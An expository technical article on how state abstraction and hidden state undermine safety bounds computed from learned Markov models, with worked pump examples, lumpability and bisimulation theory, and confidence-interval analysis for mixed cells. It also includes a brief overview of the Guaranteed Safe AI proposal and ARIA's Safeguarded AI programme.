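# State abstraction errors and hidden state in learned Markov models used for verification

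## Learned Markov models and the guarantees drawn from them

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states, with a probability for each possible move from one state to the next. Engineers use such models to calculate how likely a drone, a network protocol or an industrial machine is to end up in a dangerous condition. Real systems have far too many states to list, so engineers group them into a finite number of cells and treat each cell as one state. The probabilities of moving between cells are often unknown, and engineers estimate them from recorded runs, which produces a learned Markov model. A program then uses the model to compute a bound on the probability of an unsafe event, with a confidence level of typically 95% or more.

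Such a bound can be wrong because of sampling error or abstraction error. Sampling error, which comes from too little data or unlucky data, shrinks as the data grow, and the confidence level accounts for it. Abstraction error arises when a cell groups together real situations that have different futures. More data does not reduce this error, and the confidence level does not account for it.

### Who relies on these models

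Learning Markov models for verification grew out of model checking, which automatically checks a formal model against a formally stated requirement. Building the model by hand is slow, and old or third-party components may have no documentation to build it from. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) therefore presented an algorithm that builds the model from logged inputs and outputs, and tested it on slot machines. More recently, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) checked models of a drone flying through disturbances and a spacecraft following a trajectory. These models divide continuous space into regions and have between 787 and 7,200 states, with up to 14.9 million transitions.

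Some researchers want to extend this style of guarantee to AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that a powerful AI system should come with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that proves or bounds the system's compliance relative to the world model. The world model need not be a Markov model or come from data, though they discuss learning it. They require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where feasible. They acknowledge that a more abstract set of states can make verification easier but predictions worse. On their scale of 0 to 5 for world models, a trained black-box simulator is level 1. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning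 roughly that its possible behaviours include all the real ones.

These proposals have not yet produced such a guarantee for a frontier AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about how such systems behave. The British research agency ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple's direction to pursue the idea, but the programme has since changed course. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so there was little point in funding a separate team to build specialised ones. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, described timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for AI as less likely and made cybersecurity the first application.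 The plan still lists Markov processes among the modelling languages that the programme's tools should support. ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59m, of which £22m goes to eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA has dropped a planned second call for applications to physical systems, the area where a learned Markov model would fit most naturally, though the first-round projects continue.

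Researchers are still pursuing learned world models that are fit for formal analysis. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision of agents that learn such models, and cites earlier work in which the abstraction error can be measured.

### States, actions and the Markov property

A pump example illustrates the definitions. A fresh pump becomes worn with probability 0.1 per time step and cannot fail in that step. A worn pump fails with probability 0.2 per step. Staff replace a failed pump with a fresh one, which takes one step.

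| Now | Next step: fresh | Next step: worn | Next step: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Failed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The concrete states of this system are fresh, worn and failed. A concrete state is a full description of the real system at one moment that determines the probabilities of what happens next. The table represents a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states S and, for each state s, a probability P(s, s′) of moving to each state s′. The probabilities in each row add up to 1.

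What makes it a *Markov* chain is the Markov property. Given the present state, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the future. In symbols,

Pr(next state = s′ | whole history up to the present state s) = P(s, s′).

A worn pump fails with probability 0.2 whether it wore out a moment ago or twenty steps ago, so once we know the pump is worn, its maintenance history doesn't help us predict failure.

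If the staff could choose at each step between running the pump and servicing it, the table would need a separate set of rows for each choice. The model would then be a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability P(s, a, s′) depends on both the state s and the action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) define a Markov chain as an MDP with one available action in each state and show how fixing a policy turns any MDP into a Markov chain. The pump example can therefore represent a more complicated machine under a fixed controller.

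The engineer rarely gets to work with concrete states. Suppose the pump's operators have no wear sensor and log only whether the pump is running or has failed. Their log has two cells, also known as abstract states. The abstraction map, usually written φ, is the rule that assigns each concrete state to its cell:

φ(fresh) = running, φ(worn) = running, φ(failed) = failed.

For a drone, the map φ might round position and velocity to the nearest point on a grid, so that all the concrete states rounded to the same point form one cell. Choosing φ is a modelling decision that the engineer often makes before collecting any data. The concrete states have the Markov property by definition, but whether the cells have it depends on whether the concrete states within each cell all have the same probability of moving to any given other cell.

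### From logged runs to a worst-case probability

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard routine as a loop that samples the system, infers intervals for the unknown probabilities, and solves the resulting model. An abstraction map can be added before this loop.

The engineer runs the real system or a simulator many times and logs the states and actions. The abstraction map replaces each logged state with its cell, which turns the log into a list of triples (c, a, c′), where c is a cell, a is the action taken there, and c′ is the next cell. If the system took action a in cell c on N occasions, and k of those led to c′, the estimated probability of moving to c′ is k/N.

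An estimate alone guarantees nothing, so the engineer puts an interval around it. The simplest recipe, which *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives as the standard one, uses Hoeffding's inequality. For an allowed error probability γ, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

δ = √( ln(2/γ) / 2N ).

Four times as much data halves the width of a Hoeffding interval. The final answer depends on all the intervals at once, so *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) divides the allowed error equally among the unknown transitions. A model with 1,000 of them and an overall error of 5% gets 1,000 intervals at 0.005% each. Each Hoeffding interval becomes only about 1.7 times as wide, because its width depends on the allowed error γ through a logarithm. The paper uses a tighter interval designed for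 counts of successes and failures.

The counting step assumes the Markov property. Schnitzer and colleagues state that this property lets them treat each logged triple as an independent trial with a fixed probability of success, like repeated tosses of one coin. Hoeffding's inequality, as used here, relies on the trials having this form.

The cells, actions and intervals together form an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of an exact value. It represents a family of ordinary MDPs, one for each way of picking values from the intervals so that the probabilities for each cell and action add up to 1. The last stage is to find the worst member of this family. By convention, an imaginary opponent called nature picks the values that make the outcome as bad as possible.

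For a single cell, nature's best move is easy to compute. Suppose that the next cell is safe with probability between 0.90 and 0.95, near the limit with probability between 0.04 and 0.08, and unsafe with probability between 0.01 and 0.03. The calculation starts every successor at its lower bound, which uses up 0.95, and then assigns the remaining 0.05 to the most dangerous successor first. The unsafe cell gets 0.02, which brings it to its maximum of 0.03. The cell near the limit gets the other 0.03, which brings it to 0.07, and the safe cell stays at 0.90.

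To cover many steps, the program works backwards from the danger. It gives each unsafe cell the value 1 and every other cell the value 0. In each round it recomputes the value of every cell that is not unsafe, as the average of its successors' values under nature's worst choice:

V(c) ← max over permitted p of Σ p(c′) · V(c′).

After n rounds, V(c) is the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe cell from c within n steps. If the controller is not fixed, the program also maximises over the controller's actions. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) note in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* that checking an MDP against a formula of temporal logic, a language for richer requirements about the order of events, also typically reduces to computing the highest or lowest probability of reaching some set of states.

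The routine performs well when its assumptions hold. In one test, Schnitzer and colleagues had a drone cross an obstacle course under weather that varied between trial environments. They certified a success probability of 0.7100, and the true probability in the worst environment they sampled was 0.7110. But the learning program received the benchmark's 4,096 actual states, logged without an abstraction map, so the close match is evidence about the statistics but not about the choice of cells.

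### The wording of the guarantee

Written out in full, the claim that comes out of the procedure reads roughly like this:

> With 95% confidence, *the true Markov decision process on these cells* lies inside the learned intervals. Therefore, under the given controller, a system *starting from cell c* reaches *an unsafe cell* within n steps with probability at most p.

Referring to "the true Markov decision process on these cells" assumes that the cells are right and that such a process exists. Schnitzer and colleagues prove a corresponding lemma, that the interval model contains the true, unknown MDP with at least the stated probability. If the system's concrete states are the cells, that MDP exists and the lemma applies to it. For the pump log, no such MDP exists, because running pumps don't share a single probability of failure. The probability is 0 for some running pumps and 0.2 for others.

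The phrase "starting from cell c" has the same problem, because it applies one bound to every concrete state in the cell, including the worst. The phrase "an unsafe cell" is accurate only if the border between safe and unsafe states follows the cell boundaries. If the danger threshold is 80 degrees and a cell covers 75 to 85, entering that cell in the model is not the same event as reaching a dangerous temperature in the plant.

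"95% confidence" means that, over very many repetitions of the study, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, a misreading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists among its common fallacies. Here the assumptions include the repeated tosses of one coin, so the confidence level also depends on the cells, even though the phrase doesn't mention them.

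The percentage also depends on assumptions about the sampling alone, and practitioners get those wrong too. Many tools compute intervals, find the final bound too loose, gather more data and compute again, using the full error allowance each time. Kueffner and colleagues show that this is invalid and that it undermines the correctness proofs of most earlier work in the area. An estimate that keeps updating will fall outside a fixed-confidence interval infinitely often, so a procedure that uses the data to decide when to stop can stop when the interval is wrong. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the sampling continues. Their tool also needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

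The engineer must also know which transitions are possible, or at least a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Otherwise, no finite log can rule out a very rare transition into a dangerous state, and guarantees about events without a deadline are impossible in general.

Better statistics can repair the first of these defects, and engineering knowledge can often supply what is missing in the second, but neither corrects a badly chosen cell.

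### The pump's bound and the pump

Suppose the operators' log contains 15,000 steps that began with the pump running, and 1,000 of them ended in failure. The estimated failure probability is then 1/15 per running step. This matches the real pump's long-run failure rate, because a pump spends an average of ten steps fresh and five steps worn before it fails.

The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

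1/15 ± 1.96 × √( (1/15)(14/15) / 15,000 ),

or about 0.063 to 0.071. Nature picks the upper end at every step. A running pump then survives five steps with probability (1 − 0.071)⁵, and the engineer reports that five-step survival is at least 0.69, with 95% confidence.

The true figures follow from the table. A worn pump survives n steps with probability 0.8ⁿ. A fresh pump either stays fresh or becomes worn in its first step, so its survival probability F(n) satisfies

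F(n) = 0.9 · F(n − 1) + 0.1 · 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, with F(0) = 1,

and the solution is F(n) = 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. At n = 5 this gives 0.85 for a fresh pump and 0.33 for a worn one.

The reported bound of 0.69 on five-step survival is true but loose for a fresh pump, and more than double the true probability for a worn one. It fails narrowly even for a typical pump. In the long run, two thirds of running pumps are fresh and one third are worn, and a pump picked at random from these has a five-step survival probability of 0.68. The learned model applies the same failure rate of about 1/15 at every step, but among real pumps that keep running, the worn share rises from a third towards a half, and the failure rate rises with it.

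If the operators collect a hundred times as much data, the interval shrinks tenfold, to roughly 0.0663 to 0.0671, and the reported bound rises to about 0.707. Sampling error is now almost zero, but the worn pump still survives five steps with probability 0.33. The extra data have therefore moved the bound slightly further from the truth and made it look more precise.

For a single step, the interval from the original log extends 0.004 to either side of the estimate, which is the sampling error the engineer has allowed for. The gap between a worn pump's failure probability, 0.2, and the learned 1/15 is 0.133, more than thirty times as large. This gap comes from within-cell variation, the difference in transition probabilities between concrete states that share a cell. Switching to the more cautious Hoeffding interval lowers the bound only to 0.67, still twice the worn pump's figure. An interval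 that covered both kinds of pump would have to run from 0 to 0.2, and no formula based on the counts alone would produce it.

The log contains evidence, beyond the totals, that the cell "running" lacks the Markov property. If it had the property, a pump replaced one step ago would be as likely to fail next as any other running pump, and about 67 of the 1,000 replacements would fail in their first running step. None do, because a new pump has to wear out before it can fail.

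## Choosing the states: when merging preserves the Markov property

To avoid cells like "running", which mixes pumps with different futures, an engineer has to choose the partition (the division of the concrete states into cells) carefully. For the model to give exact answers about safety, the states in each cell must be either all safe or all unsafe, and they must all have the same probability of moving to any given cell.

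### Labels that hide an unsafe state

A label is a fact about a state that the safety requirement mentions, such as "failed" or "too hot". A model checker uses only labels to identify which states the requirement refers to, so a wrong label can make its result wrong even when every transition probability is right.

Suppose a worn pump contaminates the product, and the requirement changes from "the pump does not fail" to "the pump never runs worn". The log still has only the cells "running" and "failed". If the engineer labels "running" as safe because most running pumps are fresh, the model has no contaminating state, so the computed probability of contamination is 0 over any number of steps. But a fresh pump becomes worn within five steps with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

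The cautious rule is to label a cell unsafe if any of its members is unsafe. Labelling errors can then only make the computed danger too high. For the pump, this rule gives a contamination probability of 1, which is valid but useless, and the only real remedy is to measure wear. When the requirement is to reach a goal, such as a landing pad, the cautious rule is to label a cell as the goal only if all of it lies on the pad.

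The engineer can often place a grid line exactly on the danger threshold, so that no cell straddles it. The boundary of a round no-fly zone will still cut through some square cells, and the engineer labels those cells unsafe.

### Lumpability

Correct labels leave open whether the cells form a Markov chain. John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell answered that question in a 1960 textbook. Write P(s, B) for the total probability of moving from state s into any member of cell B. Their condition is that for every pair of cells A and B,

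P(s, B) = P(t, B) for all s and t in A.

The shared value becomes the probability of moving from A to B in the merged model. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the theorem and discusses Kemeny and Snell's example of the weather in the Land of Oz. A nice day follows rain with probability 1/4 and snow with the same probability, so rain and snow can share a cell called "bad weather". Nice days and rainy days cannot share a cell, because snow follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a rainy day with probability 1/4. Whether a merged chain is Markov can therefore depend on which states are grouped.

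The pump fails the condition when fresh and worn are merged into A = running, with B = failed, because P(fresh, B) is 0 and P(worn, B) is 0.2. Merging either of the other pairs also fails. Fresh and failed pumps differ in their probability of becoming worn (0.1 against 0), and worn and failed pumps differ in their probability of becoming fresh (0 against 1). The only lumpable partitions are therefore the two trivial ones, with all three states separate or all in one cell. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that some chains have no others.

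The operators' log records a hidden Markov model, in which the observer sees only a function of the underlying Markov chain's state. According to *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022), merging states produces such a model in general. Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where an abstraction can turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one.

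The Kemeny–Snell condition, also known as strong lumpability, holds if and only if the merged process is Markov from every starting distribution (*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, 2026). Weak lumpability requires only that the merged process be Markov from at least one starting distribution (*State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces*).

A variation on the pump example shows why the weak version cannot support a safety bound. Suppose that staff take the first pump and all replacements from a second-hand store where half the pumps are fresh and half are worn. After one step, 45% of these pumps are running and fresh, 45% are running and worn, and 10% have failed. The survivors are again half fresh and half worn, so the same arithmetic applies at every later step. A running pump in this log therefore fails with probability 0.1 whatever its recorded history, and the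 cell "running" has the Markov property. With unlimited data, the learned model would put five-step survival at 0.9⁵ = 0.59, but a worn pump would survive five steps with probability 0.33.

The merged model is correct for a pump drawn at random from the store but wrong for each kind of pump. (The original pump is not even weakly lumpable, because each replacement is always fresh and the mix then changes over time.) A model needs strong lumpability to give an exact answer that applies to every concrete state in a cell.

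### Bisimulation and the properties it preserves

Strong lumpability takes no account of labels. A single cell that contains every state always satisfies it, since each state moves to the only cell with probability 1, but the resulting model cannot answer any question. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou adapted the condition to labelled chains, and their version is called probabilistic bisimulation. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, give the standard definition. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same cell satisfy

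label(s) = label(t), and P(s, C) = P(t, C) for every cell C.

For a Markov decision process, the second equation must hold separately for each action. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, call such a partition homogeneous, and they later developed the theory with Matthew Greig. If servicing returned every running pump to fresh condition, the equation would hold for fresh and worn pumps under the action "service" but not under "run", so the two states could not be merged.

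Verifiers usually write their requirements in a logic such as PCTL, which can express statements like "the probability of failing within ten steps is at most 0.01". Bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same formulas of PCTL and of its extension PCTL\*, as *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) explains. An engineer can therefore check the small model and apply the result for each cell to every state in it. In Markov chains, states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas are also bisimilar, but this is not always true in models that include a choice of actions.

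Strong lumpability without the label condition gives the right probability for every sequence of cells and the right long-run share of time in each cell, but these figures can be used to answer a safety question only if all states in a cell have the same labels. Weak lumpability gives the right probabilities only from particular starting distributions. A looser relation called weak bisimulation, which is unrelated to weak lumpability, preserves the part of PCTL that does not refer to the next step, according to *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015).

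### Partition refinement on a small chain

When the transition probabilities are known, a program can find the coarsest bisimulation. It starts with the largest cells that the labels allow and splits a cell whenever two members have different probabilities of moving to some current cell. It stops when a full round produces no split. The chain below has five states, and the fifth, "failed", is permanent.

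| Now | Next: s3 | Next: s4 | Next: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| s3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| s4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The labels give two starting cells, {s1, s2, s3, s4} and {failed}. In the first round, the program compares each state's probability of moving to "failed". This is 0 for s1 and s2, but 0.1 for s3 and s4, so the larger cell splits into {s1, s2} and {s3, s4}.

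In the second round, s1 moves into {s3, s4} with probability 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and s2 does so with probability 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Their different probabilities of moving to s3 and s4 have no effect because s3 and s4 now share a cell. Both s3 and s4 stay in that cell with probability 0.9 and fail with probability 0.1. No cell splits, so the program stops with three cells. The merged chain spends one step in the first cell and then fails with probability 0.1 per step, so its probability of failure within five steps is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, the same as in the original chain starting from either s1 or s2.

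If the failure probability of s4 rises to 0.3, s3 and s4 no longer match in the first round, and the cells become {s1, s2}, {s3}, {s4} and {failed}. In the second round, s1 and s2 also separate, because s1 moves to {s3} with probability 0.5 and s2 does so with probability 0.2. Changing s4 alone has broken both merges, and the reduced model is as large as the original. The five-step failure probability is now 0.55 from s1 and 0.68 from s2, so no single value for a merged cell could be right for both.

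Even raising the failure probability of s4 from 0.1 to 0.1001 would have invalidated both merges, although it would hardly have changed the five-step probabilities. Approximate bisimulation, covered in a later section, allows for such small differences.

Refinement can also separate states that a particular question doesn't need to distinguish. In both versions of the chain, all four working states eventually fail with probability 1, so they could share one cell if the question is only whether the chain ever fails. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* calls bisimulation arguably too fine for simple reachability questions like this one.

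The procedure is fast, with a running time proportional to (m + n) log n for a chain with n states and m transitions (*Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement*, 2018). It can remove most of the states when engineers designed the system and its probabilities. In the tests by Fatmi and colleagues, the model checker PRISM reduced one model of Crowds, an anonymity protocol, from 111,294 states to 81 in about a fifth of a second.

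### Physical systems and estimated probabilities

Physical systems rarely allow such merges. For example, suppose a drone moves forward 20 cm per step, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 cm, and the cells are 1 m long. From the middle of a cell, its next position averages 70 cm, three standard deviations short of the boundary, so it crosses with probability 0.001. From the 90 cm mark, it crosses with probability 0.84. Smaller cells reduce this difference, but even with cells 1 cm long, two positions in the same cell can differ by up to 0.04 in their probability of crossing a given line. *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008) states that in practice the lumpability condition never holds exactly.

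Symmetry is an exception. If a plant has two identical pumps and the requirement treats them alike, the states "first worn, second fresh" and "first fresh, second worn" can share a cell. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* describes how symmetries of a chain can guarantee that a partition is lumpable.

Finite data cannot establish that a merge is exact, even when it is. An exact merge requires certain probabilities to be exactly equal, and any finite log that fits two states with the same failure probability of 0.1 also fits two states whose probabilities differ by some small amount. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, distinguishing 0.1 from 0.1001 takes about 140 million visits to each state, and a smaller difference takes more.

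Data can, however, rule out a merge. Jernigan and Baran (2003), in *Testing lumpability in Markov chains*, use a chi-squared test to screen out groupings that destroy the Markov property. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) tests whether the present observation is enough to predict the next one, then adds earlier observations one step at a time. It accepts the first version that the test does not reject, and treats the process as partially observed if every version is rejected. A short log therefore tends to favour a simple model, because the test has too little data to reject it. The second-hand pumps are a harder case, since their log is Markov and no test on the recorded cells could reveal the worn pumps, however long the log.

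Partition refinement on estimated probabilities can also merge states that are not bisimilar. Fatmi and colleagues compare a state that the system never leaves with a second state, identically labelled, that it leaves with probability ε per step for a state with a different label. The two are bisimilar only if ε is 0, because with any larger ε the system is certain to leave the second state eventually. Suppose that ε is 0.001 and the log contains 1,000 visits to the second state. With probability 0.37 the log shows no departures, in which case the engineer would estimate ε as 0 and merge the states. But from the second state, the system has probability 0.63 of reaching the differently labelled state within 1,000 steps, and that state may be the dangerous one.

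Fatmi and colleagues therefore define a stricter relation, robust bisimilarity. The definition uses two copies of the chain, one started from each state, whose random moves can be coordinated in any way that keeps each copy's own probabilities correct. The states are robustly bisimilar if some coordination brings both copies to the same concrete state with probability 1. In the small chain, s3 and s4 are robustly bisimilar while their failure probabilities are equal, because the copies can fail at the same moment and "failed" is a single state. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* that bisimilar states are robustly bisimilar exactly when small enough errors in the probabilities cause only small differences in behaviour. However, robust bisimilarity shrinks the Crowds model only to 38,770 states, compared with the earlier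 81, and the computation took 49 minutes.

### Learned abstractions

When the input is a camera image, nobody can list the concrete states and compare their transition probabilities, so a neural network may have to learn the abstraction map. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) proved that such a map gives a Markov model if it meets two conditions for every policy that chooses actions from the cell alone.

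One condition concerns actions. Two consecutive cells must give the same probabilities for which action the agent took between them as the two underlying concrete states would. The other is a ratio. If z is the present cell, z′ the next cell and x′ any concrete state in z′, then

Pr(z′ | z) / Pr(z′) = Pr(x′ | z) / Pr(x′).

Rearranging the equation shows that the mix of concrete states inside z′ must be the same whichever cell the system came from. The original pump violates this condition because running pumps are all fresh immediately after a replacement and mixed later. Allen and colleagues use this idea in their definition of a Markov abstraction, which requires that the history before the present cell not help predict which of that cell's concrete states the system is in. Their definition is stricter than the Markov property alone, which a single cell containing every concrete state would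 satisfy.

The proof assumes that each observation identifies the state that produced it. If wear shows on the outside of the pump, a camera image meets this assumption, and a network could learn to separate fresh pumps from worn ones. If the wear is inside the casing, no function of the current image can recover it, and the model needs memory or another sensor.

Allen and colleagues approximate the conditions by training the network to predict the action from two successive abstract states and to tell real successive pairs from shuffled ones. In an earlier workshop version, Allen, Parikh and Konidaris acknowledged that nothing during learning directly ensures that the conditions hold. They tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid that the agent saw only as noisy images. In the 2021 version of that test, an agent using the learned abstraction did as well as one given its true coordinates. But a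 network trained only to predict actions did about equally well, and Allen and colleagues had shown by a counterexample that this task alone does not make an abstraction Markov. Good performance on the grid is therefore weak evidence that the abstraction is Markov.

A learned map can meet both of the theorem's conditions exactly and still be unsuitable for verification. The second-hand pumps meet them because there is only one action to infer and the cell "running" is half fresh and half worn whatever came before. A learned map could therefore merge the two kinds of pump and produce the survival figure of 0.59, which is false for every worn pump. Allen and colleagues regard bisimulation as too restrictive for reinforcement learning, where an agent needs good predictions on average. But a safety bound has to hold for each concrete state in the cell, and bisimulation's extra restrictions ensure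 that it does.

### Grids, predicates and clusters

Engineers choose cells by laying a grid over the measurements, by starting from the conditions in the safety requirement, or by clustering states that behave alike.

A grid is simple, and an engineer can choose it before seeing any data, but it needs a large number of cells. Dividing each of a drone's three position and three velocity coordinates into 20 intervals gives 20⁶, or 64 million, cells, most of which will contain no logged data. The grid also divides open sky as finely as the space beside an obstacle.

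Starting from the requirement puts detail where the requirement needs it. The engineer writes predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "temperature above 80" or "closer to the wall than the stopping distance", and groups states with the same answers into cells. If the predicates include every condition in the requirement, no cell can mix safe and unsafe states. Dean and Givan's algorithm can then refine this partition until it is homogeneous. The algorithm can avoid listing every state because it works from a description of the system in terms of variables, but it needs the transition probabilities. In a continuous system like the drone, the splitting may never end, so the engineer has to stop at some tolerance and account for the variation that remains.

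Clustering works in the opposite direction, by grouping many small states according to their estimated behaviour. One measure of a grouping's quality, described in *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains*, is how much the concrete state improves the prediction of the next cell when the present cell is already known. In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits, it is

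H(next cell | present cell) − H(next cell | present concrete state).

The measure is zero exactly when the partition is lumpable. For the pump log it is about 0.11 bits per step. It is an average weighted by the time spent in each state, so rare states contribute little. If pumps wore out with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.1, the measure would fall below 0.01 bits. A clustering program would then be far more likely to merge fresh and worn pumps, even though a worn pump would still fail with probability 0.2 per step.

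An engineer who uses clustering can limit the errors it introduces by clustering separately within each label, which rules out labelling errors, and by checking the rarest members of each cell individually. Clusters fitted to a log also depend on chance features of that log, so the transition estimates should come from a second log that was not used to choose the cells.

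## Estimating transitions: what a confidence interval covers when a cell is mixed

Most cells in a physical system are mixed, meaning they contain concrete states with different futures. An engineer can still estimate a transition's probability from any log by dividing the number of times it occurs by the total number of transitions out of its starting cell. For a mixed cell, this estimate approaches an average over the cell's concrete states, with weights that depend on how the engineer collected the data.

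### Visitation weights

The estimated probability of moving from cell c to cell c′ under action a is k/N, as before. Each of the N occasions happened in some concrete state s, although the log doesn't show which. Let N(s) be the number of occasions that happened in s, and k(s) the number of those that led to c′. Then

k/N = Σ [N(s)/N] · [k(s)/N(s)], summed over the concrete states s that the system visited in c.

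As the data grow, k(s)/N(s) approaches the true probability P(s, a, c′). The other factor, N(s)/N, is the visitation weight of s, written w(s), which is the share of the visits that happened in s. The estimate therefore gets close to

Σ w(s) · P(s, a, c′).

In the pump log, two thirds of the running steps began with a fresh pump and one third with a worn one, so the estimated failure probability approaches (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × 0.2 = 1/15. In the log of second-hand pumps, half the running steps began with each type, so the same formula gives 0.1. Each type of pump behaves the same way in both logs, so the estimates differ only because the mix does.

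The weights can also differ between actions. Suppose experienced staff can hear when a pump is worn and usually service it. The steps logged under "run" then come mostly from fresh pumps, so running an arbitrary pump looks safer than it is.

When the transition probabilities are known, the designer of the merged model can choose the weights. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls these weights "disaggregation probabilities" and treats them as design parameters. An engineer who learns the model from a log cannot choose the weights and usually cannot find out what they were.

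### A counterexample with four states

The confidence intervals described so far treat the outcomes of successive visits to a cell as independent draws from one distribution. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed with a small example that this assumption can fail even when the underlying system is a Markov chain. Their chain has four concrete states. Cell A contains states 1 and 2, cell B contains state 3, and cell C contains state 4.

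| Now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 (cell B) | Next: 4 (cell C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cell A) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 (cell A) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 (cell B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (cell C) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The system starts in state 1, and an observer who sees only the cells records where it goes after each visit to A. The first visit leads to B with probability 0.6. If it does, the system returns to state 1, and the second visit again leads to B with probability 0.6. If the first visit leads to C, the system returns to state 2, and the second leads to B with probability 0.4. Overall, the second visit leads to B with probability

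0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the two outcomes were independent, the probability that both are B would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. (The published figure, 0.321, is a misprint.) The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The first outcome carries information about which concrete state the system will be in on its next visit to A, so it helps predict the second outcome.

### The inequality that loses its premise

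Learning algorithms often rely on an inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003. It measures the error of a whole row of transition probabilities by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute errors over all possible next states. For N independent samples from one distribution over m next states,

Pr(L1 error ≥ ε) ≤ (2ᵐ − 2) · e^(−Nε²/2).

With three cells, 1,000 samples and an error of 0.1, the right-hand side is 6 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.04. The engineer can then be about 96% confident that the row's total error is below 0.1, and therefore that the estimated probability of any next cell, or group of next cells, is off by less than 0.05.

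The inequality assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed. Samples from a mixed cell can violate both assumptions. Starre and colleagues show that either violation alone would be harmless. If the samples were independent but came from different distributions, a small change to the proof would give the same bound for their average. If they were dependent but identically distributed, a 2008 argument by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman would apply.

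We can see why the second repair works for an ordinary Markov chain by giving each concrete state a shuffled deck of cards, with a next state written on each card. Each time the system visits a state, it draws the next card from that state's deck and moves to the state written on it. Earlier cards affect when the visits happen, but the first N cards in a deck are still N independent draws from one distribution. A mixed cell has a deck for each of its concrete states, and earlier cards determine which deck supplies the next draw, so we can no longer conclude that the first N draws from the cell are independent and come from one distribution.

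Starre lists several published analyses of learning with merged states that have this gap because they assume independent samples. Other analyses avoid it by proving results only for infinite data, or by assuming that the learner already has a model.

An engineer with a simulator can avoid the dependence by resetting the simulator to a chosen concrete state before each sample. Starre gives a guarantee for this case too. The estimate for a mixed cell is still an average, but the engineer now controls the weights.

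### What the martingale bound covers

To handle samples from the real system, Starre and colleagues compare each outcome with the concrete state that produced it. Let X₁, X₂, … be the concrete states in which the successive visits to a cell took place. For visit i and a possible next cell c′, define

Dᵢ = (1 if visit i led to c′, otherwise 0) − P(Xᵢ, c′).

Given everything that happened up to visit i, including the concrete state Xᵢ, the expected value of Dᵢ is 0, so the Dᵢ form a martingale difference sequence. The proof can use Xᵢ even though the log doesn't contain it. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that the sum of such a sequence is far from zero, and it doesn't require the terms to be independent.

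To cover all next cells at once, the proof gives each cell a plus or minus sign. The L1 error equals the largest signed sum of the individual errors over all 2ᵐ ways of choosing the signs. Applying the inequality to each choice and adding up the failure probabilities gives, for a fixed number N of visits,

Pr(L1 error ≥ ε) ≤ 2ᵐ · e^(−Nε²/8).

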